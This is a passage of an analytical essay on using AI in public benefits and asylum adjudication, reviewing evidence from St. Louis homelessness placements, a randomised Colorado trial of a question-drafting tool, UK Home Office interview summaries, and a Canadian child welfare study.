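These objections matter more if officials' discretion does some good. There is evidence that it can from homelessness services in St. Louis. Between 2007 and 2014, before scoring tools replaced their discretion, caseworkers there could send a household to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which is scarcer, more intensive and generally better at preventing a return to homelessness.

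No official formula existed, so Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, inferred one. They trained short decision trees, at most four levels deep, to predict placements from 34 recorded facts about each household, and they counted any departure from the prediction as discretion. Caseworkers departed from it in 3,065 of 12,546 cases. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each household stood to gain from transitional housing:

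*gain = chance of returning to homelessness after shelter − chance of returning after transitional housing*

Caseworkers gave transitional housing to 688 households that the simple rule would have sent to a shelter. Their average estimated gain was well above that of random groups of the same size drawn from everyone the rule would have sent to a shelter. Caseworkers also sent 749 households to a shelter when the rule would have given them transitional housing, and the estimated loss for these households was about the same as for a random group. Caseworkers therefore seem to have been good at choosing whom to move up to transitional housing, but no better than chance at choosing whom to move down to a shelter. In both directions, they made exceptions mostly for less vulnerable households.

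The gains are estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same household in the other programme. A more complex statistical model predicted the placements much better than the short trees did, using the same kind of recorded data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing, against 0.76 and 0.87 for the trees. The researchers take this as evidence that caseworkers were consistent. It also helps the case for automation, because it suggests that much of what guided caseworkers was already in the database, where software could learn it. But consistent decisions can still be unfair. The simple rules favoured households headed by men for transitional housing, possibly because of health needs.

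In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask when caseworkers make exceptions. They model a caseworker who can override the standard rule only *K* times over *T* periods, because beds and managers' patience are limited. She should use an override when the gain now at least equals the value of saving it for later. With two periods and one override left, that value is the expected gain in the second period. If half of all periods offer no gain and the other half offer 10 points on average, she should act now for a gain of 5 points or more.

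Under the model's assumptions, how often she overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. She should save her overrides for the largest gains if most are modest but a few are enormous, such as preventing an imminent safety crisis, and use them early if the gains are all fairly similar.

The St. Louis records are partly consistent with this account. Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down to a shelter after a week in which more people than usual had left transitional housing; an increase of one standard deviation, about four exits, was associated with 19% lower odds. The odds of an override of any kind were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues treat the Monday result as descriptive only, since weekend staffing or a different mix of cases could explain it. Saving scarce places for those who gain most is sensible,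 but a household's chance of an exception may then have depended on how many other people had recently moved out.

### Officials' own failings

Having a human decide does not guarantee careful judgment or honest reasons. Officials get tired, make mistakes and discriminate, like the Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants. Carmen Campbell had a hearing, but the judge did not follow up on what she told him.

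Officials' written reasons may not be their real ones either. An adjudicator with forty files to finish can refuse a claim on a first impression and then pick a paragraph from a template. Pasquale and Malgieri accept that judges sometimes start from a snap judgment, but they rely on the process of writing out reasons to correct it, and an adjudicator who uses a template skips most of that process. Their objection to generated reasons therefore also applies to some of the reasons agencies already send out.

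Coan and Surden insist that choosing between people and models requires comparing them task by task. This comparison weakens the objection about reasons most, because people and models can both give false reasons, but only the model can be run again. It weakens the objection about accountability less, because only a human adjudicator can be disciplined for carelessness. But a person who signs forty refusals a day without time to read them exercises very little discretion, even if claimants can blame that person for the decision.

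## The case for models that assist adjudicators, and the Colorado trial

A model could help a busy adjudicator prepare for a decision by finding the relevant regulation, flagging that the employer and the claimant give different dates, or drafting questions for each of them. Daniel Ho and colleagues at RegLab, a Stanford research group that builds and tests software with government agencies, argue that this kind of help can improve decisions while a person still makes them. They tested the idea in a randomised trial in Colorado, and the results were less favourable than the adjudicators' own opinion of the tool.

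### Risk depends on the use

Regulators often classify a whole field, such as public benefits, as high-risk and require the same safeguards for every use of AI within it. A draft US government memo of November 2023 covered any system that would "meaningfully influence" a decision about benefits. It would have required agencies to assess each system's impact, consult the public and, where practicable, let people opt out. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) object that risk can vary more between two uses within one agency than between fields.

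They arrange possible uses by how much each would probably influence the outcome. In the care worker's case, some of the steps might look like this, from least influence to most:

| Use of AI | What it would do with her claim |
|---|---|
| Text recognition | Turn scans of her two letters into searchable text |
| Error checking | Warn the adjudicator that a draft decision gives the wrong leaving date |
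| Grouping similar cases | Put her claim next to other resignations over family care |
| Fraud flagging | Mark her claim as suspicious |
| Preliminary decision | Recommend a refusal, which an adjudicator reviews |
| Full automation | Refuse the claim without anyone reading it |

If checking forms for blank answers counted as AI review and many people opted out, the agency would have to run two systems side by side, and everyone would wait longer. Martin and colleagues take their alternative from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court made the procedure owed to a person depend on what is at stake, the risk of error and the cost of more safeguards. They similarly want AI systems with more autonomy to get more scrutiny. The final memo, in March 2024, narrowed the definition but kept a single yes-or-no test.

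A tool's influence is hard to predict, however, because it depends on the people who use it. If adjudicators always sign the tool's "preliminary" decision, that decision is final in practice. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this danger of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and want agencies to test the tool and its users together.

The milder kind of help has a precedent at the Social Security Administration. Since 2017 its staff have used a program called Insight, which checks disability decisions for about 30 possible faults, such as an age rule that does not fit the claimant's date of birth. Insight does not decide cases or recommend remedies. The agency also built a model that estimated each claimant's chance of winning. It used the estimates to take likely winners first, but did not show them to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing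 the result. Glaze and colleagues cite internal studies that link Insight, which Glaze created, to better and faster work, but they acknowledge that formal evaluation has been limited.

Some states have come much closer to automation. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe how Wisconsin trained a model on past unemployment decisions and let it release claims that were on hold during the pandemic. The model could clear a claim or leave it for staff but could not refuse one, which is close to what Pasquale and Malgieri recommend. Its projected error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% depending on the week, although an official said that it "made no mistakes".

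Nevada planned a tool that would read the transcript and evidence from an appeal hearing and recommend a result, reportedly cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials stress that a referee reviews every recommendation, but a referee who spends five minutes on a case cannot read much of the transcript, and so has little to check the recommendation against. Such tools may also conflict with federal rules that reserve eligibility decisions for civil servants.

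### How the Colorado tool works

The Colorado tool is further removed from the decision. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, who announced the project for the US Department of Labor, wrote that it would support "non-discretionary" parts of adjudicators' work, such as sorting out the claims that need more fact-finding. After observing adjudicators, the researchers chose to focus on the follow-up questions adjudicators send to claimants and employers. Many adjudicators kept their own banks of questions and would search for one, paste it into the case system and edit it to fit. Newer staff found it hard to know what to ask, and an incomplete set of questions can lead to another round and a longer wait.

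Magesh and colleagues divided the job between two models. The first reads the claimant's account and the employer's reply and suggests topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chooses among these topics and can type her own instructions. The second model then drafts questions, which she can edit, delete or add to. For the care worker, the first model might suggest her request for day shifts as a topic, and the second might draft questions about when she made the request, whom she asked and what answer she got.

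This work probably does involve discretion. An adjudicator can weigh only the facts she has, and her questions largely determine which facts those are. At Carmen Campbell's first disability hearing, careful weighing could not have made up for the questions the judge did not ask.

Because of privacy rules, Colorado required that claimants' records stay inside its own secure computing environment, which ruled out sending them to the leading commercial models. The researchers instead used open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run on their own systems. Both parts of the tool are versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of the task.

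The agency's records contained many questions but no matching instructions to train a model on. The researchers therefore used larger models to infer instructions from the real questions, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11". One of these models also cleaned up the wording of the questions, which adjudicators had often written in a hurry. The question-drafting model was trained on 46,000 such examples, all from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. In Coan and Surden's terms, this moved some of the judgment about what to ask to the managers who picked the examples.

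LLaMA-3 was released in 2024, and agencies can now run much stronger open models under the same privacy rules. A version of the tool built on one of these would probably write better drafts. It is less certain to save adjudicators time or change their decisions, because those results also depend on how adjudicators use it.

### Eight adjudicators and 200 old claims

The trial had a crossover design, in which each participant works both with and without the tool at different times. Magesh and colleagues chose it because adjudicators differ so much that comparing two separate groups would have required many more of them. The agency selected the eight adjudicators who took part, partly based on who was interested and available.

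The researchers drew 200 past claims from 94,279 cases in which the worker had quit, as the care worker did, and left out any that the eight adjudicators had originally handled. Each adjudicator wrote questions for ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. That would have produced 800 drafts, but one adjudicator was promoted partway through, so the total was 788.

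Six of the agency's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated which draft would be better to send to a real person on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The researchers deliberately set no criteria for a good draft. The 1,598 comparisons covered drafts by adjudicators with the tool, drafts by adjudicators alone, unedited drafts by the model, and the questionnaires the agency had sent when the claims were live.

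The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft. If it had no effect at all, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Adjudicators finished some simple claims faster, but on complicated ones the time they spent editing cancelled out the time the model saved. Their drafts grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3 on average, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.002). The reviewers' main verdicts were these:

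| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool or adjudicator alone | No clear difference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Adjudicator with tool or model alone | Adjudicator with tool (p < 0.001) | 202 |
| Model alone or original questionnaire | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone or original questionnaire | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |

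The adjudicators liked the tool much more than these figures suggest, and an agency that had relied on a user survey would probably have bought it. All eight called it very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and the other two sometimes, although only four thought it saved them time.

### Why the comparison with past work misled

A comparison with past work would also have favoured the tool. The model's unedited drafts beat the questionnaires Colorado had actually sent by 54% to 31%, though with 90 comparisons the result is not very secure. A vendor with only that result could have claimed a large improvement. But adjudicators working without the tool beat the old questionnaires by an even wider margin, so most of the apparent improvement came from something about the trial rather than the tool.

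Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference. The eight volunteers may have been better than the average adjudicator. They also worked without backlog pressure, and the trial software showed all the details of a claim on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). If time and a clearer screen explain the difference, Colorado could improve its questions by providing both, with or without a model.

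The researchers are more hopeful. They argue that because real adjudicators face backlogs, a model that writes better questions than rushed staff could raise quality when claims surge and agencies hire many inexperienced people. This is plausible, but a trial without time pressure cannot confirm it. The researchers also say that the model performs much like an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That goes too far, because their own reviewers preferred the drafts of adjudicators working alone to those of the model alone.

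The pilot won a national award in 2026. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* reports that the awarding body singled out the team's commitment to evidence and evaluation. Some publicity for the project has been less accurate than the research. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, from Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, describes "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions", but the trial showed no meaningful time savings and its participants did not decide any claims.

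The same caution applies to figures from other states. Ohio used generative AI to produce a shorter, plainer version of its unemployment adjudication manual. A state official told StateTech (2026) that staff now spend roughly 30% less time on research, and the agency projects that claims could move about 5% faster. A searchable manual is a low-risk use of AI and may well save time. But without comparing staff who have the new manual with staff who don't, under the same conditions, it is hard to tell how much of any change the manual caused.

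Simpler software has not always sped up decisions. Ho and colleagues recount that after Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare food stamp renewals, the average time to a decision went up. Officials thought that staff had too little training, distrusted the bot and repeated its work.

Interest in a tool can also fade after people start using it. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County who help people find and claim benefits. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time. The pilot gave no conclusive evidence that the chatbot made the caseworkers' work less burdensome.

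### The finding about consistency

Magesh and colleagues do report that the tool may narrow the gap between adjudicators. They grouped participants by how often each said the model had helped them find new topics, and two answered "often". With the tool, these two asked 1.1 more questions per draft on average, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to unassisted ones (96 comparisons, p < 0.001). Reviewers had rated the pair's unassisted drafts well below their colleagues', a gap that disappeared with the tool.

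The ninety-six comparisons involve only two people. Because both worked with and without the tool, it may well have helped them, but two people are too few to show much about how many others it would help. Magesh and colleagues also grouped participants by their survey answers, which is a problem because people who say a tool helped will tend to be those whose work improved, even if some of that improvement was luck. They suggest that less experienced staff may gain most. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not group participants by experience, and they describe the eight as relatively experienced.

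The trial also closed a gap only in the quality of adjudicators' questions. It used old claims, so no claimant answered the new questions and no adjudicator made a new decision. Two adjudicators who ask equally good questions may still disagree about whether a father's stroke and a refused change of shifts amount to good cause.

### Whether people check what the model gives them

The Colorado adjudicators seem to have treated the drafts critically. They kept 22% of them unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest. Reviewers preferred the final versions to the model's drafts. Magesh and colleagues see no evidence of automation bias in this, but the adjudicators had time to edit, and the researchers had not planted any errors for them to catch.

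*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles were given 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, including deliberate errors, and set the share of correct ones for each caseworker, from 53% to 100%. The results therefore do not depend on how good any particular model is.

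Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own, 57% with the chatbot's least accurate suggestions (53% to 73% correct) and 76% with its most accurate (96% to 100%). On easy questions, however, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, they scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was correct. They would have scored 100% by following the chatbot, but they ignored some of its correct suggestions.

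These caseworkers accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, so their review was unreliable. The result bears more directly on Nevada's tool than on Colorado's, because a wrong recommended decision, like a wrong suggested answer, can decide the case. A poor question from Colorado's tool mostly wastes a claimant's time, and the adjudicator can delete it. The more serious failure would be for the model to miss a topic that the adjudicator then doesn't think to add because the list looks complete. The caseworkers in the experiment also cover many programmes, whereas Colorado's adjudicators specialise in one, and "good cause" seldom has a single correct answer that an expert can verify.

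Models may also be less useful in the cases where staff most want help. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping some families under supervision for too long. They ran Llama 3.1, another open Meta model from 2024, locally on caseworkers' notes, for the same privacy reasons as in Colorado. The model could help track progress towards the goals in a family's plan. However, it failed to detect developments that take social-work judgment to recognise, and staff would have wanted an early warning in those cases.

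### What was left to people

The Colorado result is a modest gain for individual discretion. With the tool, adjudicators asked about slightly more and still weighed the answers themselves. They followed up on 87% of claims with or without it, so it did not lead them to send questions needlessly. An extra question gives someone like the care worker another chance to mention the letters to her manager. The arrangement also addresses much of the argument for an accountable human, because an official still decides the claim and answers for the result.

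The adjudicators also said that on easier claims, including those with little information, the tool helped them quickly confirm that little remained to be done. This is less reassuring, because a short account does not always mean a simple case. The second carer, who wrote a single line about her father, needs the follow-up questions more than the first. A model that takes its topics from the text has little to work with in her claim, unless it has also learned to generate questions about missing information.

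People who hope that models can restore discretion will find this too timid, since a tool that saves four seconds does not give agencies the time to examine each case. Those who insist on an accountable human may accept the Colorado tool but fear that an agency with a growing backlog will move on to recommendations, as Nevada planned to. No trial can settle whether people have a right to a human judge. Several other disagreements between the three positions, though, turn on facts about models that researchers can test:

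1. What do models keep from a claimant's account, and what do they lose? This matters even for assistance, because an adjudicator who relies on a summary, like those the UK has tried for asylum interviews, may never see a detail that the model left out.
2. Do models weigh circumstances against rules? A model that applies the rule however strong the reasons for an exception cannot restore discretion, and one that makes exceptions the law forbids would need an adjudicator to overrule it.
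3. How consistent are their judgments on the same facts? The argument for letting models decide assumes that they vary less than adjudicators do.
4. How far do nationality, race, gender and language change the result when the relevant facts stay the same? Bias matters even in a model that only assists, because it could change which questions the model suggests.
5. How easily can claimants and others sway the result? If a better-written letter or an instruction hidden in a document can change a model's answer, a human check is worth having only if the person would notice.

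## What models keep and lose from a claimant's account

In the UK, officials who decide asylum claims can now read a model's summary of what the claimant told them. A claim often rests on one long interview, in which the claimant explains what happened, who was responsible and why it would be dangerous to go home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The summary may leave out a detail, such as the date of an arrest, that makes the rest of the account believable.

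### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, runs two tools built on an LLM. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country, using the ministry's country notes. Caseworkers must open the full country note before relying on an answer. The ministry says neither tool can decide a claim.

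Johari (2026), writing on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, contrasts tools that generate summaries with software that only retrieves text. Software that finds the right page of a transcript shows the caseworker the claimant's own words, whereas a summary replaces them with new text that depends on the model's training, its instructions and how far it has to compress the story. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, said in January 2026 that summarising always means leaving things out. Summaries written by people leave things out too, so it matters which facts go missing, how often, and whether the caseworker can notice.

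The instructions given to the model probably determine much of what a summary keeps. A model told to give the main reason for the claim will produce a different summary from one told to list every threat, with dates. The Home Office has refused to release its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell which facts it has told the model to look for.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office trialled both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). For each tool, one group of caseworkers used it, a smaller group worked without it, and both logged their cases.

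| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Summaries cut the time spent reading each transcript by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that reading took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision.

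Both figures are provisional. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the ministry chose offices that were available rather than typical. The evaluation does not describe random assignment, which the Colorado trial used. Some caseworkers interviewed afterwards said the summaries saved them little time because they did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

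Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it. They withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The ministry then checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound in both groups. It concluded that the tool had neither helped nor harmed decision quality, but it had measured quality only after the specialists removed the bad summaries. The pilot therefore shows roughly how specialist-approved summaries affect decisions, and provides very little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

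The measure of quality was also rough. The ministry used Calibre, its system for recording quality checks on casework. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The ministry's own analysis for the same period gave 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. The evaluation also does not report how many decisions it sampled, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The low scores also leave plenty of room for the tool to improve quality.

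The caseworkers' opinions rest on very few people. Of the 60 who used summaries in the first phase, 26 answered the survey. Only six answered after the second phase, and the evaluation left them out. In whole people, the published percentages come to roughly this:

- 20 of the 26 said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly.
- 17 would carry on using the tool.
- 11 thought that it gave them the right amount of information.
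- 6 were not fully confident in what it contained.

The last figure has often been repeated since as "23% of users". In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, gave the pilot's 23% and 9% in a written answer, *Asylum*. He gave no newer figures, although the summaries were a week away from general use.

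### What happened after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had the search tool by July 2025. The summaries followed on 27 April 2026. Most of what the public knows about their performance comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation with two members of Parliament. It identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the ministry uses through Microsoft's cloud service. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) names the older GPT-4 instead. The government has not published any document that names the model.

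Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports results obtained through a freedom of information request, which show that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail or that a checker flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners calculated that specialists had judged 15% of the whole sample unfit for use at the second stage.

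The lower figure seems fairer, since the second review cleared nearly half of the doubtful summaries. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate of confirmed failure is probably between about 11% and 20%. That is above the pilot's 9%, but the two checks used different criteria for failure. In the pilot, missing information was enough to have a summary withdrawn. The live check has five criteria, and a summary fails only if it is not useful for finding one's way into the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A third criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low score for it does not fail the summary.

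Illingworth treats this as the central flaw in the check. He is largely right. A specialist could presumably mark a summary as useless if it missed the whole basis of the claim, but a smaller omission would pass. Suppose a claimant says she was arrested twice, the second time after she had moved to another city. A summary that mentions only the first arrest is consistent with the transcript and gives a caseworker a reasonable start, but it leaves out the best evidence that she would not be safe elsewhere in her country. The live failure rate therefore probably understates how often important facts go missing.

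The campaigners also object that the ministry checked just 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. That may well be too high as a count of summaries, since Tuckett records only about 58,500 cases awaiting a first decision in October 2025. Even at such a small percentage, 203 summaries chosen at random would be enough for a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. The more serious change since the pilot is that nobody now removes bad summaries before caseworkers receive them. Specialists check only a few.

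The search tool gets even less scrutiny. The minister's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped. Inspectors had already found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied". In their July 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers, 95 had used it and only six had used the summaries. Of the 138 who gave a view on the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, just over half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and about one in seven disagreed. Some of them were judging other tools, including general chatbots they were not supposed to use for interviews or decisions.

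A weak answer from the search tool can make a claimant's account less believable, even if the account itself is unchanged. Caseworkers judge an account partly by whether it fits what they know about the country. If a claimant describes threats from a local militia and the tool doesn't return the paragraph on that militia, a truthful account may look far-fetched.

Faster reading has not yet led to faster decisions. The Electronic Immigration Network reports the campaigners' finding that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures don't support the claim that saving 23 minutes on a transcript will shorten the queue. They also don't show that the tools slowed decisions, because staffing and priorities affect output too.

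### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

The Home Office mainly replies that a person reads everything anyway. Norris (2026), also in *Asylum*, told Parliament in a second answer that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In October a spokesperson told WIRED, as Bot Mutiny reports, that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and that the department would publish updated evaluations. If every caseworker does read the whole transcript carefully, a poor summary only wastes a little time.

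Ministers also say that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript. Illingworth argues that caseworkers would otherwise spend those minutes reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces it. This is a little too strict, because people read faster when they already know roughly what a text contains, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But readers who know the gist also skim, and they are most likely to skim the passages that the summary gave them no reason to look for.

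The care worker's claim shows why this matters. A model might summarise her account like this:

> The claimant worked nights in a care home for three years. Her father, who lives with her, had a stroke last autumn, and her sister can no longer sit with him. On 9 March the claimant found him on the kitchen floor. She gave notice that week.

All of this is true, and it reads well. A reviewer could assess it with two different measures:

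*accuracy = statements in the summary that the account supports ÷ all statements in the summary*

*coverage = important facts that appear in the summary ÷ all important facts in the account*

The summary's accuracy is 100%. To measure its coverage, somebody first has to list the facts that bear on good cause. A reasonable list has ten: the staffing cuts, the resident's fall, the two letters, the father's stroke, the sister's move, the request for day shifts, the manager's answer, the late mornings, the discovery on 9 March, and her willingness to stay if she could work days. The summary contains three of them (the stroke, the sister's move, and the discovery on 9 March). It reduces her account to the form's entry, "Personal or family", and omits every sign that she tried to keep her job.

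An adjudicator can catch a false statement in a summary more easily than an omission. If the summary gave the date as 9 February, the employer's reply would contradict it, and a quick look at the account would settle the matter. If the summary left out a letter, nothing in the file would contradict the summary, and the adjudicator would have to read the whole account to discover the omission. With a 50-page transcript, that takes the 72 minutes the tool was supposed to shorten, so checking for omissions takes about as long as working without the summary.

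References to the transcript would help with only the first kind of check. The Disclosure and Barring Service, a UK body that keeps lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, has a newer tool that gives references. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how one model searches the documents in a referral, another captions the images, and a third, an open-weight model from OpenAI, writes a summary that cites a source for each point. Automated checks then test whether each statement follows from the passages that the search returned. If the search missed a page, the summary can still match the returned passages, cite them correctly and pass the checks.

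The service lists omissions among the tool's risks and relies on its staff to catch them. About 16 caseworkers handle about 1,200 cases a month, or three to four each per working day, so they may well have time to read the files. Asylum caseworkers are under more pressure. In the inspectors' survey, 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and 84% said that senior managers put quantity first. Caseworkers under that pressure can easily ignore an instruction to read everything, particularly when a summary is already on the screen.

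The claimant and the caseworker who held the interview could each notice a gap in the summary without reading the transcript, but the claimant, who may correct the interview record, does not get to see the summary. Nearly three-quarters of the caseworkers surveyed said that their unit always or often used an arrangement called "interview-decide", in which the interviewer also decides the claim. A caseworker who remembers the second arrest will notice that the summary omits it. This safeguard is weaker if weeks pass, and it disappears if the file moves to a colleague. Tuckett counts 882 caseworkers who left between April 2024 and May 2025, a yearly rate of 42%, so files must move between caseworkers fairly often.

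Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in its first four months. Illingworth says the low count reflects the inbox more than the summaries, because voluntary channels always under-report. It may also reflect how caseworkers read the summaries. At the failure rate confirmed in the specialists' sample, even 1,000 summaries would include about 150 that were unfit for use. Caseworkers either missed nearly all of the bad summaries or did not think them worth reporting.

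Because the real prompt is secret, Illingworth wrote his own version, sat a mock interview and ran the prompt a hundred times to show how the summary changes between runs. This informal test used one interview and one person's guess at the instructions, so it cannot produce an error rate for the Home Office's tool. The Home Office could inexpensively run a similar check itself. Someone who has not seen the summary would list the important facts in a transcript. The Home Office would then generate the summary many times and count how often each fact appeared, because a fact that appears in only 60 of 100 runs reaches the caseworker partly by chance.

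A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but it might leave out almost as much. In another informal test, in October 2026, Illingworth tried four chatbots on health questions and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. The same pattern is plausible for claimants' accounts, because a model can learn to avoid false statements in general, but which omissions matter depends on the legal question and on the person who will decide it. The pilots did not compare the summaries with caseworkers' own notes, which also leave things out.

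### What never reaches the transcript

Some of what a claimant could say is lost before a model is involved. In 2023 the Home Office set a standard length of two hours for asylum interviews, with a short extension if a specialist approved it. More than three-quarters of the caseworkers surveyed said this was too short for a thorough interview. Tuckett found cases in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had failed to explore facts that mattered. Many caseworkers also used semi-scripted question guides, which they found helpful because their training had left gaps, but inspectors saw signs that using the guides led caseworkers not to listen to applicants.

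The Home Office disputes part of this. It says that since November 2024 interviews have been allowed to last two and a half hours, or three where necessary, and that the average was two hours and one minute. But nearly 18% of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 led to a further one, compared with 2.1% in a 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit. A second interview can recover what the first one missed, but only if somebody notices the omission.

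Even a model that summarised such a transcript perfectly would pass on its gaps, and it might make them harder to see. A reader of the transcript can notice that the caseworker changed the subject just as the claimant began to describe a detention. A summary might record only that the claimant was detained, so its reader would not know that the account was cut short.

Legal-aid intake has the same weakness, because it often starts from a few sentences in the applicant's own words. In the intake study *Getting in the Door*, the tool reached the right result in 73% of cases but missed follow-up questions in 63%. Those two groups must overlap, so in at least 36% of cases the tool reached the right result without asking a question it should have asked.

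An office that scored only the results would count those cases as successes. Scoring only results may be good enough for yes-or-no eligibility decisions, since many applicants qualify or fail on one obvious fact. It is a poor guide to decisions under a standard such as "good cause", which depend on how several facts fit together. The second carer, who wrote only that she had to quit to look after her dad, might get the right result without any follow-up questions from the model. But nobody would learn about the staffing cuts, and if the employer appealed, she would have no record of having mentioned them.

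These two kinds of loss need different remedies. A better summary can keep more of what is in the text, but someone has to ask the claimant for anything missing from it. Tools that suggest questions, like the one in Colorado, are useful at this earlier stage. Agencies that buy summarising tools to speed up interviews and reading may be spending their money on the wrong stage.

### Case notes about families in Canada

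The asylum figures show how many summaries were bad, but not what kind of material a model gets wrong. The Canadian child welfare study gives more detail, because a researcher labelled every note the model read. Moon and colleagues had 52,748 notes on 720 families. They selected 100 of these families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths, with 6,031 notes in total. The agency draws up a service plan for most families, which lists activities such as joining a parenting programme or working with a mediator. The researchers asked the small, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether each note showed progress or work on an activity in the family's plan.

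The researchers told the model to summarise the note first and then answer from the summary. The study is therefore also a small test of deciding from a summary, although it did not measure what the summaries left out. The notes averaged about 250 words, far shorter than an asylum interview.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labellers would reach by chance:

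*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the shortest cases the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes. Chance would have produced about 50.5%, so kappa was 0.299 ÷ 0.495, or 0.60. It was lower in the longer cases:

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
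|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The share of relevant notes that the model missed hardly changed, but the model got worse at rejecting notes unrelated to the plan, and did this worst in the second-longest group. The researchers traced many of these errors to the plans' wording. For example, an activity might be to "develop a safety plan", which has a specific meaning in child welfare, and the model would then accept any note that mentioned safety. The researchers had also removed names for privacy, so the model could not always tell which parent a note was about, though the human reader could usually work it out from pronouns and context.

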